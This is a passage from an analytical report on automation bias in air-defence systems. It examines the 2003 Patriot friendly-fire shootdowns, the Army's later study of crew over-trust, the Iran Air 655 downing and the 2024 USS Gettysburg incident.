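Pilots and air defenders became warier after the Tornado shootdown. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot who believed that a Patriot radar had targeted him fired a missile at the battery, damaging the radar but hurting nobody, according to NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reposted news report. Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier Kitty Hawk, wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries", Riggs reports.

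Commanders on the ground had their batteries put the launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the system could then stay in automatic mode and keep choosing targets, but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. He thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

Hawley's accounts differ on when this practice began. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he wrote that it became standard in some units after the two shootdowns. In his 2017 account, it was already in force when the second one happened. The 2017 version fits better with the accounts from 2004, in which an order to bring the launchers up came just before the missiles were launched. Perhaps a few units adopted the practice after the Tornado was shot down and others followed after the F/A-18 was.

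In semi-automatic mode, the operator approves firing at a particular track. Under the standby rule, making a launcher ready took the place of that approval and let the computer fire at whatever it had already selected. This was a weakness because officers also ready launchers just to be prepared. The same order could therefore mean either preparation or permission to fire, and telling them apart depended on everyone remembering the mode.

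### A missile that three posts believed in

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to their ship past Karbala, about 50 miles from Baghdad. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. One Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, another battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops it was defending. The matching reports made the soldiers at all three posts "increasingly confident" that they were detecting the same hostile missile.

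Agreement of this kind is much weaker evidence if the same thing can fool everyone. With the invented figures used earlier, a single alert has a 9% chance of being right. A second battery's alert would raise this to about 91% if the two batteries made their mistakes independently, but to only about 11% if whatever fools the first battery also fools the second 80% of the time. The two batteries were the same kind of system, and the command post had no radar, so it could add little to what they sent.

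The soldiers had other reasons to believe the alert. Riggs had left the second battery, Echo, before the shootdown, but unnamed sources told him that its screens showed a track with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. The track's symbol indicated that several batteries were following it, and it did not resemble any false track the soldiers had seen before. Before the war, intelligence officers had told Echo's battalion to expect heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads in this area. A crew with this briefing would have thought a real missile likely and needed strong evidence to change its mind.

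Riggs's sources said that an operator could call up further data on a track, including whether it was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Nobody at Echo had time to look before the missiles launched. About 100 miles to the south, the system at another battery, Alpha, changed its classification of White's companion from an unknown target to a ballistic missile. Alpha was further from the front, so its officers had more time. They had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the second aircraft survived.

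If this account is accurate, the two batteries come close to a natural experiment. They had the same type of equipment and received a similar false label on the same night, but only one fired, and the most obvious difference was the time available. Alpha's restraint shows that Patriot officers could reject a label, even one that came with an order. But the account relies on anonymous sources, and the comparison is rough because Echo saw the supposed missile coming towards it and Alpha may not have.

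Central Command did not explain why the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, there was no missile, only a false track produced by radar interference. The Patriot interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. Ten years earlier, Hawley had written that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is closer to what Central Command said.

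The difference matters for judging the operators. If the track was White's aircraft, mislabelled, anyone who checked its speed would have seen the mistake. If interference created the track, the displayed speed may have been false too, in which case the operators could have discovered the error only through information from outside Patriot, such as a warning that friendly aircraft were passing.

False tracks were already a familiar problem. Before the invasion, Riggs was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when a ballistic missile appeared on the screens. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. They later told Riggs that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had experienced similar trouble, but according to an internal Army report, nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines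 in Kuwait. The crews near Karbala therefore knew that the system could display missiles that did not exist, but they had no reliable way to identify them.

### An order with two meanings

According to the Post's article, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. But according to Central Command, as quoted by NBC News Clone, the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and two missiles were then launched. Central Command added that "proper procedures for obtaining launch status were violated", but did not say which procedures or who violated them.

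According to Hawley, the tactical director at the battalion post said, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot in the rush, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Riggs's sources also described an order to bring the launchers up, which set off an automatic launch.

On this account, nobody decided to fire at the track. Automation bias may help to explain why soldiers at three posts believed in the missile, although a frightening briefing and apparently independent reports also gave them reason to. It does not explain the launch, which the director did not intend. The main cause of the launch was confusion about the mode, and a rule that used one order for two purposes made that confusion possible. Commanders had introduced the rule because they no longer fully trusted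 the automatic mode.

It is harder to say whether a clearer rule would have saved White. A separate order to fire would have given someone a few more seconds to check the track's speed or ask about friendly aircraft. The soldiers at Echo might have done what Alpha's officers did, or they might have fired anyway, since they were confident and thought they were the target. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe that requires operators to consent explicitly before the system engages a track.

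The equipment did not reveal the mistake afterwards either. Riggs's sources said that the screens showed the ballistic missile as destroyed and that the crews were euphoric. Hawley has never believed the launch crew knew for certain that it had hit an F/A-18. A crew that judges its decisions by the console display can end up trusting the system more after an error like this.

The next day, according to Riggs's sources, Echo's radar displayed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system enough to act. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft, in which case the officers were right not to fire. But if they had stopped believing any of the system's labels, they would have ignored a real missile too.

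The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller specifically authorised it. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for this, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Patriot made no more launches, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Air Force still held this authority. A controller who knows where friendly aircraft are is a far more independent check than a second soldier at a Patriot console, but is of little use against a threat that arrives before he can answer.

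### Who was to blame

Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was not negligent and had acted within its rules. American Forces Press Service reported in May 2004 that nobody faced charges or discipline. In December 2004, according to The Washington Post, a Central Command spokeswoman told reporters that "no disciplinary action was warranted" over the F/A-18 shootdown.

Hawley describes a harsher finding in the second case. An Army board recommended that a general reprimand the tactical director for not terminating the engagement, judging that he had enough evidence to do so after the launch. Both accounts could be true, because commanders can decline to impose a punishment that a board recommends. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, had asked for a review of the findings, and they were released more than 20 months after the shootdown. Neither account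 establishes whether the director was reprimanded.

Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning an example of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by what people learned later. The short time available supports his view. White's father said that, according to Navy officials, his son had radioed that he saw two missiles launch and tried to evade them, and that the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds. The director would have had about that long to realise that his order had caused a launch, doubt a track that two batteries had confirmed, and order the crew to abort. Alpha's officers did question a similar track, which gives the board some support, but they did so before launching.

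None of the accounts gives the exact time the soldiers had before the launch, and these ten seconds don't measure it. Riggs writes of "precious seconds", and Hawley quotes a general who spoke of "one minute of panic", but he was describing the work of Patriot crews in general. The British board's estimate of one minute applies only to the Tornado.

White's father, a former Air Force pilot, did not hold the soldiers responsible. He blamed the Army for not warning pilots that Patriot radars were showing friendly aircraft as missiles. Such a warning might have led pilots or planners to stay farther from the batteries, but it would not have helped the operators tell an aircraft from a missile.

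### What the inquiries could not establish

Riggs reports that none of the electronic recorders in Echo's battalion was working, so investigators had little evidence for reconstructing what the screens displayed and when. The Defense Science Board said that in Patriot's fratricides there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". Its full report and those of the Army's own boards are classified.

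In a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, Ding (2024) argues that boards of inquiry tend not to investigate how a system was designed, because their members are typically military operators who want to avoid implicating the senior officials responsible for procurement. Ding bases this on an interview with an expert on military accidents. The British board is a partial exception, since it criticised the criteria in Patriot's computer, but it had no power over an American system. The Ministry of Defence's published recommendations cover the Tornado's IFF, airspace planning, and passing the findings on to the Americans, but do not include changing the classification criteria.

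Inquiries also start from launches that went wrong, so they can miss cases where crews held back. Alpha's decision to hold fire and Echo's refusal to act on fifteen tracks would be valuable evidence of how Patriot crews treated the computer's labels, but neither caused any deaths. Both became public through a reporter's sources, and press accounts of Central Command's summary do not mention them.

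The Tornado's attackers were found to have followed their rules of engagement, but that finding leaves open the most important question of how carefully they considered whether the track could be an aircraft. They would have complied whether they studied the track for most of the minute they had and fired reluctantly, or fired as soon as the IFF query went unanswered. Their witness statements are a poor guide to which happened, because the soldiers already knew that they had killed two allies.

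## What the US Army found about why Patriot crews trusted the system

The boards of inquiry examined what happened on two nights in 2003. Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch and commanded its base at Fort Bliss, Texas, wanted to know how the branch had drifted into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable. In 2004 he brought in the Army Research Laboratory to find out. Hawley led the study, which was named Patriot Vigilance after Vane's diagnosis.

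Hawley reports that Vane had complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators and of their "absolute trust in automation". Vane's email to the laboratory described a crew's work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Poor vigilance and excessive trust are different problems. An operator who lacks vigilance fails to notice something on the screen, whereas the crews of 2003 noticed the false missiles and believed they were real. Despite its name, the project mostly set out to explain why they believed this.

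### How the trust built up

The project staff spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the inquiry files, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train and operate. They briefed Vane that October. They drew a diagram of causes that went back to decisions engineers and commanders had made years earlier. At Vane's request, they did not review the operators' actions again. Most of the inquiry files are still secret, so the public knows the Army board's criticisms mainly from the phrases Hawley quotes.

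The diagram starts with "undisciplined automation", which means automating a task without regard for how that affects the people who remain. Hawley found that Patriot's designers and testers had paid little attention to which tasks automation left for the crew, whether soldiers could do those tasks, or how to train soldiers for them.

One of these leftover tasks was catching the computer's mistakes. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the fault, and training courses and written procedures did not cover it, so most crews were not taught to expect it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for classification errors, but never tested whether they could.

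The branch taught crews to be confident in Patriot. Hawley describes a culture of "trusting the system without question", which grew after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Crews could go on believing that the system would never confuse an aircraft with a missile. The British board described their training in nearly the same words, so the two accounts may share a source and should not count as separate confirmations.

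Training added to the problem. According to Hawley, instructors taught air battles much as they taught equipment setup, through what the Army's board called "rote drills". Evaluators passed crews that performed the drills correctly, which led crews and commanders to think the crews were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the battery and battalion stations. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

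Automation bias comes at the end of this chain, and Hawley's team placed most of the responsibility on the designers, trainers and commanders who came earlier in it. This seems fair, but it doesn't settle why the crews accepted the computer's labels. They may have done so because they had been told the computer never made a certain mistake, in which case accurate information should help. They may also have stopped looking for evidence once they had a label, a habit that could persist even in crews that knew about the fault. The project's findings mostly concern what the Army taught, which supports the first explanation. Detecting the second would require measuring what crews did when a label conflicted with other evidence, and Hawley's published accounts contain no such measurements.

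### What the 18% measures

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the 2003 war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Hawley gives this "unacceptable" 18% rate of mistaken engagements as the reason for Vane's request. The rate is a share of engagements, not the classifier's error rate.

That error rate is the number of friendly aircraft that the computer mislabelled divided by the number that it tracked. The 18% uses neither figure. It counts a mislabelled aircraft only if a battery fired, so it omits the aircraft that Alpha battery spared, any aircraft among the fifteen tracks that Echo battery declined to engage, and every aircraft that the computer labelled correctly. The Defense Science Board put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions, given 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot batteries in the region.

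The number of mistaken engagements depends on three quantities:

mistaken engagements = *N* × *f* × *a*

*N* is the number of sightings of friendly aircraft, *f* is the share that the computer labels as missiles, and *a* is the share of those false labels that end in a launch. Suppose *N* was 2 million. If every false label led to a launch, two mistaken engagements would mean that the computer mislabelled one sighting in a million. If only one false label in ten led to a launch, the computer mislabelled ten in a million and the crews stopped nine out of ten of its mistakes, but the 18% would be the same.

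The share of engagements that were mistakes also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had engaged 90 Iraqi missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up about 2% of engagements. The share is also uncertain because there were only 11 engagements. If they are treated as independent trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

The count gives a rough idea of how reliable the system's labels were for the tracks that batteries engaged in this war. Nine of the ten tracks engaged as ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles, so crews had some grounds for trusting that label. The only track engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado, so no engagement in the war supported trusting that label.

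### Other crews, other explanations

The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American batteries in the war. All of them belonged to the branch whose culture and training Hawley criticises, but almost none of them shot down a friendly aircraft. His chain of causes can explain why the risk was high throughout the force, but the particular failures of those nights, such as the missing communications equipment and the ambiguous order about launchers, are also needed to explain why the Tornado and the F/A-18 were the aircraft lost.

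The study had no comparison group, so it could not show that rote training caused the over-reliance. That would require giving the same false tracks to crews with different training and seeing which crews fired. Another 22 batteries from four coalition nations were in the region, and their training may have differed, but Hawley did not use them as a comparison in his accounts. Alpha's officers, who came from the same Army, showed restraint, which suggests that time to think could sometimes make up for poor preparation.

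Outside critics looked for the cause in the equipment. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), the physicist Theodore Postol, who had exposed Patriot's poor record in 1991, suggested that batteries standing close together picked up one another's radar signals and generated false targets. He also thought the interceptors' homing was at fault, because they made large course changes to reach the jets. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, blamed the software. Raytheon pointed to the weaknesses in identification and shared information that went beyond Patriot.

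Hawley's account is consistent with all of this, since it begins with a computer that misclassified tracks. The disagreement is over what to fix, because operators with better judgement might still not have recognized a false track that interference had created. Hawley thinks developers had spent years seeking technical fixes without making the computer and crew together reliable enough.

The Army information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (September 2003), written before he joined the investigation, supports his emphasis on training. It names training and poor interoperability as possible contributors to the friendly-fire incidents. Coyle told Government Executive that tests across the services in the early 1990s had found communications problems when air-defence units tried to tell friend from foe.

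### False targets in 1991

In the first week of the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot batteries fired at targets that did not exist. The Department of Defense later counted 20 false targets and found reports that batteries had fired 22 or 24 missiles at them. Signals from radar planes, jamming equipment on fighters, airport radars and other sources entered through the unshielded back of Patriot's radar, and flawed software treated them as targets. At that stage the computers fired automatically, and soldiers had no part in the decision.

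The false targets began on 18 January, and an Army document credited a battery with intercepting a Scud that day. The first real missile attack in the Kuwait theatre did not come until the evening of 20 January. People who knew of the launches believed that missiles had been on their way, and most reports were not corrected until after the war. The mistakes were therefore recorded as successes. Similarly, Echo's screens in 2003 showed a destroyed missile after the F/A-18 was hit.

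The Army changed the software and fitted improvised shrouds to the backs of the radars. Units also switched to a manual mode in which operators decided when to fire. The Department found no evidence that Patriots engaged false targets after 23 January, and presumed that the equipment and software fixes were the reason. It does not say when units switched to manual mode, so it is unclear from its account whether operators ever stopped a launch at a false target.

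In 2003, batteries were again using automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Hawley says that the Army left the 1991 war "very full of itself regarding Patriot" and became complacent. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reports that crews in both wars successfully engaged missiles in a fully automatic mode that operators only monitored. This is hard to reconcile with the Department's account of a change to manual firing, though practice may have varied between units or changed during the war.

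Patriot's success was also in doubt. President George H. W. Bush said in 1991 that it had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, but a congressional investigation concluded the next year that it had shot down no more than four of 47, according to MIT Technology Review. If the investigators were right, much of the Army's confidence in the automatic system came from interceptions that never happened. The Army then dropped the manual check that units had adopted when the system fired at targets that did not exist.

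### A warning in print

In 1992, while working on another Army project at Fort Bliss, Hawley urged the people who developed the system and its training to be cautious with automatic mode. He writes that he "got nowhere" and set out his case in an unpublished paper. After the shootdowns, he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A senior warrant officer on the investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

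That is Hawley's recollection of a compliment, and the 1992 text is not public. The version the laboratory published in 2005 cites research from after 1992 and discusses the 2003 war, so it cannot show what he had foreseen. Better evidence comes from *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), a report to the Army on work from 1992 and 1993. It warned that operators whom automation had removed from direct control would be slow to detect abnormal situations and lose their skills. It also observed that the military tended to train people for automated systems in much the same way as for manual ones.

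Hawley's forecast covered the kinds of failure to expect. He has since said that his profession is good at predicting what errors people will make with a machine but very weak at predicting when or how often. An expert who expects trouble from automation may also find it wherever he looks, but Hawley wrote his forecast down nine years before the event.

The 1994 report also proposed an alternative to Patriot's two modes, in which operators would divide the work with the computer task by task and change the division during a battle. For example, they might identify some or all tracks largely by hand, then let the computer handle the engagement. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the computer normally identified the track and a human authorised the shot. In the automatic mode, which the Army had come to favour, the computer did both unless an operator intervened. Hawley's version would have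 put the human at identification, the step where Patriot went wrong in 2003, though it would also have required more time and skill. He was not sure that such ideas would work and planned to test them in a simulator, but the contract ended for lack of funds before the simulator was complete.

### Testing the repaired system

The Defense Science Board finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team briefed Vane, and reached similar conclusions. Nobody from the laboratory appears on its list of briefers. The board judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success" but found three main shortfalls: the system's largely automatic operation, the failures of Mode 4, and the weak links between Patriot and other air-defence systems. The agreement between the two groups is some evidence for their conclusions, although both learned about the accidents largely from the Army.

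The Board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of major system actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairing Mode 4 and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. In the Army magazine Field Artillery (2006), Hawley quoted another recommendation from the classified report, that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". He added that rehearsing the events of 2003 would not be enough, because the next surprise would be different, and that crews had to avoid both blind faith and wholesale mistrust.

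The Board expected crews in future wars to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, so they would need to exercise more control with less time to do it.

The Army put many of its fixes into a new version of the software, Post-Deployment Build 6, and added a fire coordination centre to the battalion's command post. The centre resembled the combat information centre on the Navy's Aegis ships, and if it worked, it would take over firing decisions from the existing stations. More people with a wider view might supply the independent check that the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had lacked, but they would have to do it quickly. Hawley puts the decision time in that case at less than ten seconds, while the British board estimated about a minute. If Hawley's figure is right, a larger team would have had very little time to confer.

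A unit trained for the trial from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's staff grew alarmed as they watched soldiers complete the scheduled training without reaching the required performance. The test ran from mid-2006 into early 2007. Hawley reports, without giving a count, that fratricides and conditions that could lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Units dropped tracks, wrongly matched their tracks with other units' tracks, or lost their network connections, as they had in 2003.

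By then the whole branch had heard that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, so the results suggest that a warning alone was not enough. But they are weak evidence of automation bias, because a lost connection is a technical fault that can mislead a sceptical crew too. The soldiers' poor preparation also made it impossible to separate the effects of the new software and the coordination centre from those of the crew's low skill. Hawley says that testers scripted some events around the soldiers' weaknesses, which would have hidden part of the problem.

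The Pentagon's operational test office assessed the same trial in *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. It found that the new software increased some operators' workload and that some tasks demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Patriot worked much better with other air-defence systems than it had in 2002. But the Army had only one simulator of the necessary kind, so it could test only one battery at a time and could not properly recreate the situation near Karbala, where two batteries had reported the same false missile to one command post.

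Hawley says his team then came under "enormous pressure" to support the software's release on the promise of later fixes. The request for release mostly ignored the crews' difficulties. He attributes this partly to Army testing rules, which treated soldiers' performance as a support issue, not as part of how well the system worked. The evaluator could make a programme manager submit a plan for repairing equipment, but could not demand a plan from the commands in charge of training.

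Hawley has an interest in this argument, since it implies that the Army should listen more to human-factors specialists like him. But he also criticizes his own profession. He reviewed 20 years of human-factors reports on Patriot and found no discussion of the crews' shrinking ability to supervise the system or their need for deeper expertise. Earlier evaluators had noticed some of the symptoms but let others dismiss them as training problems, most of which were never addressed.

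### What had changed by 2017

The laboratory continued working with the air-defence branch for five years. Its main proposal was deliberate practice, in which expert instructors take crews through cases chosen to challenge them. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that a trial with soldiers from an operational unit gave positive results. Units could afterwards buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which he considered more important. Frequent changes of personnel also broke up crews before they became proficient. He estimated that even moderate skill takes several years of full-time work.

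In his 2017 account, Hawley credits the Army with accepting that the system is not always right. Instructors now include incidents like those of 2003 and show trainees how to query a classification, and more people oversee a decision to engage. But training was not much longer than before, and similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

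His central claim is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Official policy requires "positive human control", which he says can amount to little more than having "a warm body" at the console. The earlier arithmetic supports this, because even in semi-automatic mode, approval from a crew that cannot tell true alerts from false ones adds no information.

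Taken literally, the claim goes slightly too far, because an unskilled crew may freeze, fire late or refuse a correct alert, none of which the computer would do by itself. In 2007 and 2011 Hawley presented expertise as the way to restore human control, but by 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon. If he is right to doubt that people can supervise such systems reliably, better training would reduce errors but would not make the crew a dependable check.

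The test office, DOT&E, which is outside Hawley's profession, found in its report for 2017 that training was still inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had been in tests of the three previous software versions. It had written about one of those tests that Patriot was too complex for its operators' capabilities and training. The report for 2018 again listed long-standing training shortfalls, along with new problems in how the system and its operators worked together, although DOT&E rated the new software at least as effective overall as the old.

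These are judgements about skill, and the public versions do not measure how often operators accepted false labels. In the 2017 trials, Patriot hit all five of its flight-test targets, but the office found its crews unprepared for complex fights. Flight tests mostly show whether the radar, computer and missile work. The office had also recommended that the Army use test units with a representative range of skill and stop announcing when targets would launch, since a crew that knows a target is coming has little reason to doubt the alert.

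### The successor system

The Army is now fielding the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which links different radars and launchers. In principle, a battery linked this way would not be isolated like the one that shot down the Tornado. According to DOT&E, a new radar will share its information through IBCS to give soldiers a common view of the airspace. A track observed by several kinds of sensors is better evidence than one from a single Patriot radar, unless the same thing fools all of them.

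Two flight tests of the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS) in 2025 had good results, but neither could show whether soldiers would refuse a false target, because the targets were ones they were supposed to destroy. ASDNews' *Integrated Battle Command System Proves Performance in Flight Test* (2025), which carries the manufacturer's account, reports 32 successes in 32 flight tests since 2015. In the August 2025 test, IBCS and the new radar tracked and classified a target, and IBCS calculated how to engage it. DVIDS's *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System* describes soldiers using the system against two manoeuvring cruise missiles in October 2025, at the end of a longer operational test.

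Classified reports may contain such evidence. DOT&E issued one on the new radar in April 2025 and planned another after further testing in fiscal 2026.

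## Incidents with other military systems, 1988 to 2026

In 1988, the crew of a US Navy cruiser shot down an airliner that its own system was tracking correctly. In 2003, by contrast, Patriot crews relied on a system that was wrong. Friendly fire has continued since, and militaries have begun to use AI tools that propose targets. Commentators have cited several of these cases as examples of automation bias, but few public accounts establish that it occurred.

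### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 USS Vincennes, one of the first ships to carry the Aegis combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The Airbus had just left Bandar Abbas in Iran for Dubai, and the ship's crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter.

Suspicion first fell on the Aegis system. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the downing of the Iran Air flight would discredit Aegis, until leaks from the inquiry put the blame on the sailors. In a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

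Aegis gave the crew accurate data on the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and IFF replies, but did not tell them what kind of aircraft it was. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so, and that the decision remained a matter for human judgement. The airliner was replying in Mode 3, which both civil and Iranian military aircraft used. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew failed to recognise this. Crowe's review does not support the claim that Aegis made this identification, since in his account the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14.

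The sailor responsible for identifying contacts misidentified the Airbus. He picked up a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus was not transmitting in Mode 2. His equipment listened for replies from a chosen distance, and he had set it to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. The setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away from the airfield, so he would have had to move it by hand. Crowe thought the equipment might have picked up another aircraft's reply. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* states outright that the operator matched a signal from an aircraft on the ground to the one taking off.

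This part of the accident does resemble over-reliance on a machine. The reading was probably genuine but belonged to a different aircraft, and the crew accepted it without checking where it came from. An officer tried one independent check by having a sailor look for the flight in the published airline schedule. The sailor did not find it, partly because the room was dark, Dubai was in a different time zone and the flight was late.

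The second error concerned altitude. The captain, Will Rogers, received correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Another sailor then reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might, when it was climbing and had passed 13,000 feet. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports. Three other members of the watch supported the sailor's report, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached the same view independently. The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the mistake.

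In 1988, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes had the correct altitude for Iran Air Flight 655, but Captain Rogers acted on a wrong one. That makes the accident the opposite of those in 2003, but it is not clearly a case of algorithm aversion, because the inquiry did not show that anyone on the ship saw the system's reading and rejected it. Rogers relied on a sailor's spoken report and trusted it more than it turned out to deserve. Crowe thought this unavoidable, because a captain in battle cannot check every report himself. He did want a senior officer to confirm any report that changed the assessment of a contact just before firing. He also wanted the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which suggests that the crew had to work this out from successive readings.

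Crowe argued that the errors made no difference to the outcome. The crew had labelled the contact "unidentified assumed hostile" before anyone mentioned an F-14. The aircraft had left an airfield that also handled military traffic, was flying towards the ship and did not answer warnings. The Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers thought he needed clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, and never received it.

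The weakness in this argument is that Crowe considered the errors one at a time. He wrote that a missing Mode 2 reply would not have been conclusive, and neither would a correct altitude or the aircraft's position inside a civil air corridor. But several weak clues can be strong evidence when combined. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three was three times as likely from an airliner as from an attacker. If they were independent, they would have shifted the odds towards an airliner by a factor of 27. Whether that would have been enough depends on how likely an attack seemed to begin with, and Rogers had strong reasons to expect one. Rogers might still have fired, but Crowe's reasoning does not show that he would have.

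According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account, the crew of another ship, USS Sides, correctly judged the same aircraft to be non-hostile only seconds before the Vincennes launched its missiles. If this account is accurate, the available data could support the right conclusion, although the two crews were in different positions because the airliner was heading for the Vincennes.

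### Patriot and Aegis compared

Kahn and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compare the Army and the Navy, using the Vincennes as the Navy case. They argue that the two services have very similar machines but govern them differently, with the Army tending to defer to the system's decisions and the Navy to its sailors'. The machines' main settings correspond closely. In Aegis, a "doctrine" is a rule that the crew can switch on.

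| What the system does | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each track an identity | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| Picks out threats and leaves firing to the crew | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless the crew stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

Aegis crews can also switch on a rule that removes a track from the display if it looks like weather or other clutter. Even a sceptical sailor could not question a track that the system had already removed from his screen.

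The settings are similar enough to start a comparison, but other differences between the jobs could explain the contrast. More people help to identify a track on an Aegis ship than in a Patriot station. Crowe credited the ship's long-range radar with giving operators more time to gather data, although this advantage shrinks close to an enemy airfield. Rogers had almost five minutes to decide, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had about one. Sailors may therefore exercise more judgement because they have more time and more colleagues, whatever their service has taught them about trusting machines.

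The Navy training manual that Kahn and colleagues quote dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown. It may describe a long-standing attitude, or the Navy may have become more cautious because of the accident. The shootdown itself does not illustrate an excessive preference for human judgement either, since the inquiry did not find that sailors had distrusted the display.

According to Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*, Houthi forces in Yemen tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times between October 2023 and December 2024. During that time one Aegis crew fired at two friendly jets, or about one for every 100 attempted attacks. Patriot crews in 2003 fired at two friendly aircraft and nine missiles, so 18% of their targets were friendly. The Navy's figure looks much better, but neither figure shows how likely crews were to fire on a friendly aircraft, because neither accounts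 for how many friendly aircraft they tracked. Nobody has published that number for the Navy ships.

To isolate the effect of organisation, researchers could give Army and Navy crews identical false tracks, the same kind of test needed for rote training, or compare one service before and after a change in its rules. Kahn and colleagues did neither. Their documents show that two organisations can set different policies for similar machines, and their conclusion that neither policy prevents every accident is sound. It is plausible but unproven that either policy made crews more or less biased.

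### The Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. As in the 2003 Patriot incidents, the crew believed it was firing at missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew had identified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

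The ship's equipment should have marked the jets as friendly through IFF or Link 16, a data network on which aircraft and ships share their positions. Both systems had been failing for weeks. Seck reports that the jets appeared as "unknown", and that the investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that the systems were working. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch had taken over while the jets were returning, and nobody had told them that the IFF was faulty.

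The investigation shows that automated identification failed, but the published accounts do not show whether the software, a sailor or the captain changed the jets' classification from "unknown" to "cruise missile". The Navy blacked out many of the conclusions in the version it released, so the answer may be known but not public.

The watch's trust in the IFF is the closest thing to a documented case of over-reliance since 2003. With the invented failure rate used for the Tornado, an "unknown" label multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile by 20. If a fault in the ship's equipment hides half of all friendly replies, the same label multiplies those odds by only 2. Operators who don't know about the fault will overestimate the odds by a factor of ten, and they will make the same mistake about every aircraft in the area. Seck reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but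 did not fire on it.

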